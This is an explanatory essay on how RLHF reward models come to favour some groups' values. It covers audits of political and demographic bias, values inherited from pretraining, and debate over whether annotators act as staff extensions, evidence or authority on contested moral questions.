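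The language models that Santurkar and colleagues tested show a similar pattern. OpenAI's base model davinci matched people with incomes below $30,000 better than people with incomes of $100,000 or more (0.801 against 0.777). Davinci had not been trained on human feedback, so annotators can't have caused that difference. Text-davinci-003, which had been trained on feedback, matched the higher-income group better (0.708 against 0.692). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the leftward shift Santurkar and colleagues reported could partly reflect how the models respond to the order and labels of the options. Text-davinci-003 also usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, but this can't explain the whole shift, because a model has to choose the options that liberals prefer in order to match them.

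Flat scores could therefore plausibly explain much of Elle's ranking, but no one seems to have tested this on these reward models. One test would be to add an imaginary model that gives every option the same score and see whether it ranks the groups in the same order. Another would be to multiply each model's rewards by several constants, recalculating the ranking each time. If Southerners always stayed near the top, the result would be much more convincing.

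The surveys also cover much more than party politics. A model could prefer the left-leaning position on climate while its answers about robots, privacy or personal relationships resemble those of some other group, and averaging over 493 questions would hide this. Fulay and colleagues' result is more useful for the coalition account because it directly compares the two sides' policy positions. But it doesn't show whether a reward model would judge the same act differently depending on which side benefited.

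### Comparing rewards with people's choices

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of flat scores by using only the ranking of the answers. They checked whether nine reward models preferred the same answer as the participant in pairs of chatbot answers that PRISM participants had rated. They then calculated how often each model agreed with members of each group and took the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

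| Trait | Range of gaps across the nine models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The large gap for religion could be due to chance, because it is the difference between the highest and lowest groups, and small groups can have extreme scores by chance. For one model, a 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), while for another, a 4.5-point gap between ethnic groups was highly significant. The tests also treat each participant's many judgments as independent, so some of the p-values are probably too low.

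Participants chose what to talk about, so the cause of the gaps is uncertain. A reward model may agree less with one group because that group asked about harder subjects or rated answers less consistently. Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that the developers' annotators may have come mostly from a few regions, but they couldn't check this. They found different gaps in two reward models built on the same base model (14.9 versus 9.9 points for religion, and 8.1 versus 5.1 for location). Differences in preference data could explain this, though the developers may also have used different training methods. Political party was not among the nine traits, so the audit can't show whether the models agree more with one political side.

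*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) used texts by experts instead of chatbot conversations. All the reward models it tested treated groups differently to a statistically significant degree, and those that did best on standard tests tended to show smaller differences.

### A low score can come from defending a group

A reward model can also learn something close to the opposite of what its annotators meant. Christian and colleagues compared reward models with the users of a website where people choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked the phrase about 6,591st on average. In the single-word test, one model scored "homosexuals" among the lowest answers, below "jihadists".

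Hostile annotators could have caused the low scores for names of minority groups, but Christian and colleagues think a more likely reason is that these names often appear in offensive answers, which annotators reject. The model may then learn to give the names themselves low scores. If so, annotators who objected to racist answers would have lowered the score for mentioning the people they were defending. The same models might still score left-leaning statements about policy higher. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily misjudge whose side the annotators were on.

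Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, also found that reward models don't treat all groups alike. They tested 27 models, including some language models trained directly on preferences, and examined five reward models closely. In one test, a model had to choose between a sentence that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, chose the sentence that contradicted the stereotype in these shares of cases:

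| Type of stereotype | Share contradicting the stereotype |
|---|---|
| Religion | 60% |
| Race | 57% |
| Occupation | 42% |
| Gender | 36% |
| All types together | 49% |

The model's overall figure looks neutral only because opposite tendencies cancel out. Most of the other reward models also preferred stereotypes about gender and occupation. A simple preference for the left would not produce this mixture, since the left usually objects to stereotypes about women as well as race.

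The wording of the prompt can change such results. InternLM2-7B contradicted stereotypes in 59% of cases, but in only about 45% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. Elle found that changing the format made little difference to the order of the rewards, but tested this on only one survey question.

### Results from old models

Elle ran the tests between March and November 2024, and Fulay and colleagues published theirs that November. Reward models have changed a lot since then. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's audit is from 2026, but the five reward models it examines most closely date from 2024, and it measures stereotypes and moral judgments rather than political opinions. A search for 2026 audits found none that repeated either political test on newer reward models.

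Even a new audit of open models might not apply to the most widely used chatbots. Christian and colleagues noted in 2025 that no major laboratory had openly released a reward model. Outsiders can test how a commercial chatbot answers political questions, but its responses also depend on its other training and the company's instructions, so they don't show which answers its reward model scores highly.

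## How much of a reward model's values comes from its base model instead of its annotators?

Reward models trained only on true and false statements still leaned left, and that lean may have come from their base models. A reward model starts with all but the last layer of its base model, including what those layers learned in pretraining, when the base model learned to predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

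Christian and colleagues noticed the influence of base models when they tested how ten reward models score single words. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored versions of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest.

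Across the ten models, the base model alone explained about 27% of the variance in how differently two models ranked the words. But three of the four Gemma-based models also ranked above all six Llama-based ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. When the researchers added RewardBench rank to the regression, its coefficient was 0.69 and the base model's was only 0.05. Comparing finished models therefore couldn't establish how much of the difference was due to the base model.

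### Words of agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers, compares how ten leading reward models rank two groups of words from a dictionary from psychology that sorts words by value. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern an individual's goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others. The researchers wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and compared the two groups' median ranks.

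When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A model that just gave certain words high scores would have ranked them high in both cases, so the reversal suggests that the models differ in what they treat as good. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With a difference of 0.4, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time.

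Llama-based models favoured agency more than Gemma-based ones did, but their ten highest-scoring words still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). The top ten for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary covered the five moral foundations. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and purity. Neither set resembles the values of an American political side, since each includes only one of the two foundations that liberals stress most, care and fairness. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. The differences on authority, loyalty and purity stayed in the same direction, so they may reflect a preference for the words rather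 than the values.

Base models could produce such a preference by making some words more familiar. Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to give common words higher scores. When they controlled for how positive the words were, the tendency remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt.

### Tracing the difference back to pretraining

If the reward models inherited their preferences, the language models they were built from should have similar ones. The researchers calculated how likely small versions of Llama and Gemma were to answer each prompt with each word, and found the same split between agency and communion.

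They checked two versions of each model, one that had only been pretrained and one that its developer had also trained to follow instructions. Most reward models start from the second kind, which may already have learned from the developer's own annotators. The split was also present in the pretrained versions, so those annotators can't have created it.

For other qualities, the earlier feedback may matter more. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer version of the same test, includes reward models trained on identical preferences. Its safety test measures whether a reward model favours the right response to harmful requests. The best reward model built on the instruction-following version of Llama scored 89.6, compared with 82.7 for one built on the pretrained version. The annotators who gave the earlier feedback can therefore influence a reward model whose developer never hired them.

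To look for the largest differences between Llama and Gemma without choosing a dictionary first, the researchers asked what reward would turn one model into the other. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the word's score is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

A word that Gemma gives a probability of 5% and Llama 50% scores 0.63. A word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger ratio but scores almost zero, because both probabilities are tiny. In the comparison between the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 words and fragments, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so it is unlikely to disappear in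 larger models.

### The same comparisons, two base models

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings. One data set had about 77,000 comparisons, and from another they took samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000.

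| Reward models compared | Comparisons in training | Gap between agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still open, but smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly closed |
| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by other researchers with a different method | More than 630,000 | Still open |

With 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed early and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before the models had been through all the data once. Repeating the data didn't narrow it further. Each model had moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model had raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one had raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered them for "decision".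 The preference data reduced the difference the models started with but didn't eliminate it.

The figure of 100,000 comparisons is a rough estimate, because it is based on two values, two small base models and one trained model for each combination of base model and data set. InstructGPT's data would have exceeded it, since about 33,000 prompts with at least six comparisons each give roughly 200,000 comparisons. The experiment on feedback about gender had only 5,475 ratings of each quality. Comparisons about one dispute, such as strike-breaking, would be a tiny part of either data set.

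The exceptions in the table show that the number of comparisons isn't the only factor. Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and their preference seemed to grow during training. The models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text. The researchers suggest that this method may also preserve the base model's values, but they didn't test it separately.

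Single-word tests can give odd results. After training, Qwen's five highest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever included "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of the legal term "merchantability".

### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in full language models. In their test, someone who has baked a cake asks what a knowledgeable friend thinks of it. The model learns how many stars the friend would give the cake and chooses one of eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers then estimate how much weight the choices give to three aims:

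$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first aim is to inform the baker, the second is to make the baker feel good, and the third is to come across as having a certain balance of honesty and kindness. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing".

Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two sets of feedback, using each of two training methods. Feedback that emphasised following instructions and telling the truth made the models give more weight to informing, and feedback that emphasised harmlessness made them give more weight to kindness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. But Qwen gave more weight to informing than Llama did throughout training, whichever feedback it received.

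This comparison may understate how much influence annotators can have. Only one of the two feedback sets came from human annotators, and the other was synthetic. Half of the combinations also used the same finished reward model for both feedback sets, which left the sets less opportunity to produce different results. These four combinations had similar results on one measure, the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to project. Qwen and Llama still differed on it when trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model. A shared reward model may therefore reduce some differences between base models.

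### How the base model's values enter twice

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model looks for the model $\pi$ with the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the penalty, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_0$. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that this whole expression can be rewritten as a constant minus a distance from one particular model. The best choice is therefore that model, which is the one given earlier:

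$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

For two answers, taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$$

The base model's values affect $\pi_0$, because the starting model already gives one answer more often. They also affect the reward difference $r_A - r_B$ if the reward model inherited a preference from its own base model.

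Suppose annotators split evenly on the two answers about the bus strike, so that a reward model which learned only from them would have a gap of zero. With $\beta = 5$, the trained model would answer as follows:

| How often the starting model gives A | Inherited reward gap in favour of A | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 73% |
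| 60% | 0.2 | 80% |

If 55% of annotators preferred B, their judgments would contribute a gap of about −0.2. Assuming the two gaps add, this would cancel the inherited gap, and the trained model would still give A 60% of the time. Raising $\beta$ weakens the penalty, which reduces the starting model's influence but multiplies any gap the reward model inherited.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the first of these two routes. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model matches the reward model's split between two answers only if the starting model gives both equally often. In tests with a Llama model, one of two random answers often had a far higher starting probability than the other, perhaps partly because longer answers are less probable. If the starting model gives A 99 times as often as B, and the reward model learns that 80% of annotators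 prefer B, the trained model will still choose A 96% of the time. The paper proposes a different penalty that makes the trained model follow the reward model's split. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* points out that this solves only half of the problem, because the reward itself may carry the base model's values.

Developers also have a practical reason to use the same base for the reward model and the language model it trains, which would make the two influences reinforce each other. *RewardBench 2* reports using 17 reward models in reinforcement learning on a language model that initially scored 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. The good reward models from the same lineage raised its score to about 60. Three that started from a different version of Llama raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they were better at judging answers. Reward models also ranked text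 from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did, regardless of their preference data.

### When the training data address the dispute directly

"Love" and "freedom" are both good answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and few people would argue over the choice. The base model might matter less when a question is political and the training data cover it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with three base models. For party politics, they used 200 survey questions on which most Democrats disagree with most Republicans. They trained the models on reworded versions of some of these questions and varied the share of answers that came from one party from 0% to 100%.

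All three base models followed the mix of answers in the training data and usually exaggerated it, so a majority in the data became a larger majority in the model's answers. The training method affected this exaggeration more than the choice of base model did. On questions outside the training data, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. Feedback can therefore override a base model on the questions it covers, while the base model keeps more influence on other questions.

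A balanced set of annotators might not remove a model's existing lean. Liu and colleagues prepared 11 copies of a Llama model with political leanings from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, then trained them with DPO on equal numbers of answers from each party. The copies mostly kept their original leanings. The formula predicts this, since an even split gives a reward gap of zero and leaves only the starting model's preferences. The most partisan copies returned to the middle only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. But when the researchers trained the copies to imitate a roughly balanced set of answers, without comparisons, the lean disappeared.

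These experiments had no reward model trained on people's comparisons, and each party always gave its majority's answer. They show what happens to a lean in the starting model, but a reward model might lose its inherited preferences more easily or less easily than these models did.

### Authors have sides too

Values that come from pretraining still come from people, since journalists, campaigners and people arguing online wrote much of the text, and many had a stake in the disputes they wrote about. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports between 1.6 and 6.2 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in each data set it examined. The political stance of the pretraining data correlated at 0.91 with the base model's answers, and the stance of the instruction-tuning data correlated at 0.96 with the tuned model's answers. The researchers conclude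 that the match between data and answers was mostly in place before instruction tuning.

A correlation like this can't show whether the people who wrote the training text did so out of loyalty, conviction or experience. These explanations are even harder to separate here than for annotators, because nobody can send those writers a questionnaire. Coalitions could therefore influence a reward model through its base model even if its annotators were impartial, but the studies of base models don't establish that they do.

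The split between agency and communion is also one between general values, not coalitions. A reward model that favours agency might prefer the answer that each driver is free to decide, and one that favours communion might prefer the answer about letting colleagues down, but each should judge a strike by police officers in the same way. Researchers could test pretrained models for a double standard, before any annotator is involved, by changing only which party the strikers' union supports. If the verdict changed with the party, the double standard would have come from the pretraining text.

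## Who should decide what is rewarded on contested moral questions?

A developer can change which answer about the bus strike gets the higher reward by recruiting different annotators, combining their judgments differently or starting from another base model. Experiments can measure these effects but can't show which result the developer should want. That depends partly on why the developer asks annotators. Coyne argues that developers have given annotators three roles, usually without saying which one they meant, and that a good way to collect judgments for one role can be bad for another.

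### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, annotators stand in for the developer's staff, who don't have time to judge every answer. Annotators should answer as the staff would, and the staff can overrule them whenever they disagree. InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

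In the evidence role, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This could be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF research from 2022 in this category. The researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

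In the authority role, annotators' judgments count because of who the annotators are. Their judgments give a developer a reason to act even if it still disagrees, whereas evidence would give it a reason to believe something. Coyne compares these annotators to a small legislature. One person hired online doesn't have this authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept its decisions. Coyne defends giving annotators authority over the company that pays them by noting that governments also create independent agencies that supervise them.

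The roles of authority and evidence can be combined. For example, a jury's verdict can bind people both because the court chose the jurors at random and because juries tend to find the truth. But a developer can't combine authority with extension, because dropping annotators for disagreeing with its staff removes the independence that gave them authority.

### The bus driver's question in each role

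Suppose 30% of the town sides with the union and 70% does not. As in the earlier example, 80% of the union's supporters and 30% of the other residents prefer answer A, which criticises strike-breaking. Everyone else prefers answer B, which leaves the choice to each worker. The table adapts Coyne's advice on recruiting and instructing annotators to this case.

| Role | Question for annotators | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
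|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits company policy better? | People who judge as the staff do | Someone has misapplied the policy |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is it wrong to keep working? | People with relevant knowledge and varied experience | Someone is mistaken |
| Evidence about opinion | Would most people here think it wrong? | A representative sample, or people who know the town well | The town is divided, which is part of the finding |
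| Authority | Should the chatbot tell people it is wrong? | A random, representative sample | The group needs a fair way to settle the matter |

In the extension role, the reward depends on company policy, not the town's opinion. A developer that wants to know the town's opinion should record that 45% prefer A, because recording only a win for B would misdescribe the town. If the sample has the authority to decide, B wins a simple vote by 55% to 45%, but A wins by the same margin if the two groups have equal weight. A developer looking for the moral truth can't settle the question with either count, since most of the town could be wrong.

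InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that instruction doesn't specify which of these four questions to answer. One annotator might apply what they take to be OpenAI's policy, another might estimate what most people think, and a third might follow their own conscience. Coyne suspects that vague instructions like this partly explain why annotators often agree so little. If so, some disagreement that looks moral may come from annotators answering different questions.

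Coyne recommends splitting annotation into parts and choosing the annotators' role in each. The driver's question involves a fact (whether strikes like this one usually win better pay), a choice of tone and a moral verdict. Coyne would treat annotators' judgments as evidence about the fact and let the company decide the tone, since the chatbot is its product and affects its reputation. On politically controversial questions, Coyne favours giving annotators authority. The developer would still have to decide how much each part counts towards the reward. Coyne accepts this but points out that a single overall reward already weights the parts, less openly.

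### How loyalty affects each role

If the coalition account is right, it does the most damage to the evidence role. Suppose that working through the strike either is wrong or isn't, and that the developer initially considers both equally likely. A loyal union supporter would condemn the driver 95% of the time if working were wrong, and 80% of the time even if it weren't. When this annotator condemns the driver, the probability that working is wrong rises only slightly:

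$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80} \approx 0.54$$

If the same annotator excuses the driver, the probability that working isn't wrong rises from 50% to 80%, because $0.20/(0.20+0.05) = 0.8$. A judgment is much stronger evidence when it goes against the annotator's side than when it helps that side. A developer looking for moral truth should therefore give more weight to points on which rival sides agree than to vote totals.

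Hiring more annotators doesn't solve this problem. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of many independent judges is more reliable than any one of them if each is right more than half the time. If 101 annotators are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all take their coalition's position, the majority only shows which coalition had more annotators.

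However, leaving out everyone with a stake would be a mistake, because they often know the most. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people sometimes have to be in a situation to see how a decision would harm them. Someone from a union household may know what happens to a strike when drivers start going back to work, and the driver who keeps working may know what a month without pay does to a family. A developer could ask both for these facts and give their verdicts less weight.

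Coyne rejects the evidence role for questions that reasonable people keep disagreeing about and no independent standard settles. But on the coalition account, a dispute may also last because groups have a stake in it. People with a stake in slavery defended it for centuries, and their persistence didn't show that the question had no right answer. If group stakes keep a disagreement alive, we can't infer much from how long it lasts about whether the question has a right answer.

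Loyalty matters less in the other roles. In the extension role, it is an error that staff can correct by comparing annotators' labels with their own, though this won't correct for the staff's loyalties. If the developer wants to know what the town thinks, opinions shaped by loyalty still count. But the developer should ask people for their own views, because people often misjudge what the other side believes.

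It may be legitimate for annotators in the authority role to serve a side. Voters may support the party that promises them higher pay, and bus drivers on a representative panel could reasonably want a chatbot that doesn't weaken their strike. An annotator who defends a group's interest is then doing part of a representative's job. If the coalition account is right, it would be more important to have every side on the panel, because nobody could rely on one side to judge fairly for the others.

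But this argument doesn't justify giving a panel power over facts. Coyne would use the authority role even to decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The coalition account is a reason for more caution, because supporters of the losing candidate have an interest in the chatbot refusing to answer and could vote for that. A panel can decide whether a chatbot should give moral verdicts without also deciding whether it may report an election result.

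### Majorities, samples and equal groups

The best argument for majority rule is that it counts everyone equally and doesn't require the developer to know who is right. Coyne adds that people who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can expect to win on other issues. For example, someone who loses on the strike might win on euthanasia or animal testing.

If coalitions determine people's positions, the same people may lose repeatedly. Suppose 55% of people win each of ten votes. If people's positions on the ten issues were unrelated, only about one person in 3,000 would lose every vote ($0.45^{10}$). If the same coalition won each time, 45% would lose every vote. Real opinions lie between these extremes, but the more closely they follow coalitions, the weaker the argument that majority rule is fair because losses even out across issues.

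A representative sample makes the panel resemble the public, but the panel still needs a rule for reaching a decision. Coyne cites philosophers who think randomly chosen citizens can represent the public as legitimately as elected politicians do. Most people wouldn't want a random stranger to have power over them, but they might accept the decision of a large, representative group.

The developer still has to choose which public to represent. People in France and Texas may use the same chatbot, and a worldwide panel could overrule the majority in either place. The panel would also have to match the chosen public on political party, not just age, gender and race.

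Public opinion can also change. Freedman imagines that the researchers who founded the field of AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 had succeeded in building it, and that people today still used a system with the values of that time. Even a perfectly representative panel from 1956 would have approved rules that most people now find repressive. Freedman therefore proposes regularly adding new people to the panel. A panel with authority would need something similar to keep up with changes in public opinion, just as countries hold regular elections.

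Giving groups equal weight protects small groups that would lose most votes. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which matches the population, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people regardless of how common each group is. If the developer wants to learn how an answer could cause harm, diversity matters more, because a small group may notice a harm that everyone else misses. But when annotators have authority over what is rewarded, extra weight for a minority is harder to justify. If one group is 90% of the population and another is 10%, equal weight gives each member of the small group nine times as much influence as each member of the large one.

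Coalitions would also have a reason to fight over which groups are listed. If the developer lists bus drivers, nurses, teachers and employers as four equal groups, and the first three support the strike, the union's side has 75% of the weight, compared with 50% if the developer lists only workers and employers. Equal weight is easier to justify when a group has a particular stake in a question, as women do when a prompt insults women, than as a rule for every moral dispute.

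### A different answer for each user

Developers could avoid choosing one set of moral views for everyone by offering different models. A user could then get advice from a Catholic, socialist or libertarian point of view without anyone else having to accept that view. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, as saying that no single set of standards would please everyone in the world.

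This works better for questions that mainly affect the user. The driver's decision also affects the strikers and the passengers, who had no say in which chatbot the driver chose. If side-taking theory is correct, a chatbot that tells each side it is right would also make it harder for bystanders to agree on whom to support.

A user choosing a perspective is also different from a company guessing which one the user wants. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI gives the example of a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision. The blogger thezvi quotes the two sample answers in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*: the good one reports what supporters and critics of the decision think, and the bad one presents only the critical view. The user can still ask for a partisan answer,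 but the model shouldn't give one unasked. A reward model trained on users' ratings could easily learn to favor such answers anyway if people give higher ratings to answers that flatter their side.

### Answers without a verdict

The remaining option is to lay out several views and let the user decide. OpenAI (2025) chose this option in its October 2025 Model Spec. If someone asked whether euthanasia should be legal, for example, the model was generally supposed to describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. It was also supposed to give the strongest arguments for each position, with more space for those with more acceptance and better evidence. The exceptions were fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, which the model was supposed to call wrong.

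OpenAI argued that a chatbot should help people form opinions without steering them. The coalition account also supports this rule, because each side has less to gain from influencing the annotators if no side can get a widely used chatbot to endorse its verdict. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule could be controversial, because the model might stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

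Someone still has to decide which questions are open. Each side in a moral dispute would like its position to be considered as settled as the wrongness of slavery. Under this rule, a coalition no longer needs the chatbot to argue for its position if it can get the developer to classify the opposing view as beyond debate. *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy blog post on an earlier version of the Spec, points out that the Spec was not entirely neutral between viewpoints, citing among other examples its rules against hateful content about protected groups and content that supports violent extremism. Those rules may well be right, but they still favor some viewpoints over others.

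The rule about space again raises the question of who counts, because a position's level of acceptance depends on which population the developer measures. A view held by 45% of a town may be held by 10% of the world.

In the bus strike, an answer without a verdict may not be neutral. A chatbot that sets out both views and then tells the driver that the choice is personal comes close to endorsing answer B. OpenAI similarly argued that refusing to discuss a controversial topic is itself an agenda, because it tacitly supports the status quo. A better answer would also tell the driver that many people think this is not just a personal choice.

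Even so, presenting the best arguments of both sides seems the most defensible default for a chatbot whose users disagree. It gives a losing minority more than a majority vote would, and it gives the driver reasons to weigh. Annotators would still have to judge whether each side's case is stated well. That task suits the evidence role, because union supporters are good at telling whether an answer presents their argument fairly, even if they are poor judges of the dispute.

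### What developers do now

Written rules now settle some questions that annotators' choices once decided. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Approaching questions objectively remains a default. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec yet, so the document can't show what OpenAI's training actually rewards.

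Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses a written set of principles. It calls this document a constitution and last replaced it in January 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the constitution is meant to guide the model and make the values behind it more transparent. The blogger thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec.

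Written principles don't remove the need for judgment. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers and judges which fits the principles better. Coyne argues that this mixes the roles. The people who choose the principles are extending their own preferences, but the language model's interpretation of a word like "harmful" comes from its pretraining text. If the principle is only to avoid harm, the model has to weigh harm to the strikers against harm to the driver. Its answer may depend on whose arguments were most common in that text.

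More specific principles leave less room for this, but they are hardest to write for contested questions. The main new criticism thezvi makes of the 2026 Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The people or models that apply the rules in training then have to settle those cases.

Both companies' researchers have looked for ways to involve the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) addresses the lack of a well-defined process for collecting the public's views and using them in training. As Coyne describes the method, an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles, and a language model applies them. This comes closer to the authority role than asking people to rate answers does, because the public chooses the rule and can read it.

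OpenAI asked for comments on rules it had already written. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec. It reported that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it adopted some changes where they didn't. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) also describes feedback sessions with users and civil society organisations from across the political spectrum, and a new effort to measure political bias. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but didn't exercise authority, because OpenAI remained free to reject what they proposed.

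Much less is public about the annotators. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they had selected theirs, but Chalkidis found that major developers have since almost stopped reporting such details. To judge whether a company's annotators could represent anyone, an outsider would need to know their countries and politics, how many of them judge each contested prompt, and whether the company drops those who often disagree with its staff. Seeing the annotators' instructions for political and moral questions would also help, because they would show which role the company wants annotators to play.

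This secrecy makes it easier for a company to avoid blame. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that experts or the public made the decisions while its staff kept most control. If an answer causes harm, the company can blame the annotators. A company that openly uses the extension role at least remains responsible for its choices.

### The staff have stakes too

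That openness doesn't make the staff impartial. They may share a profession, city, income level and political views, and they have a stake in their employer's success. Coyne objects that the extension role gives power to an arbitrary few, which risks elitism and paternalism. If the coalition account is true of annotators, there is no reason to exempt the people who write their instructions.

Companies can reply that any replacement would also have a stake in the outcome. This is true, but the members of a representative panel have conflicting interests, so they can challenge one another, while everyone on the staff depends on the same company. Their stronger reply is that written rules are easier to criticise than thousands of separate ratings. Freedman makes a similar case for combining judgments by an explicit voting rule, which outsiders can inspect and dispute, instead of mixing them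 in one reward model.

Publishing a rule won't reveal every bias, because a company can apply a rule impartially after choosing it for its own benefit. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI required the model to write a critique of OpenAI if a user asked for one. This prevents an obvious kind of favouritism, but users who don't ask for criticism may still get answers that suit the company.

A strike by the annotators themselves would be a direct test. Suppose people who rate answers for an AI company stop work over pay, and one of them asks the company's chatbot whether it is wrong to keep working. The AI company now has the same kind of stake that the bus company had. If the chatbot lays out both sides for the bus driver but tells the annotator that everyone is free to decide, the difference would be a reason to suspect that the AI company's interests influenced what it rewarded.
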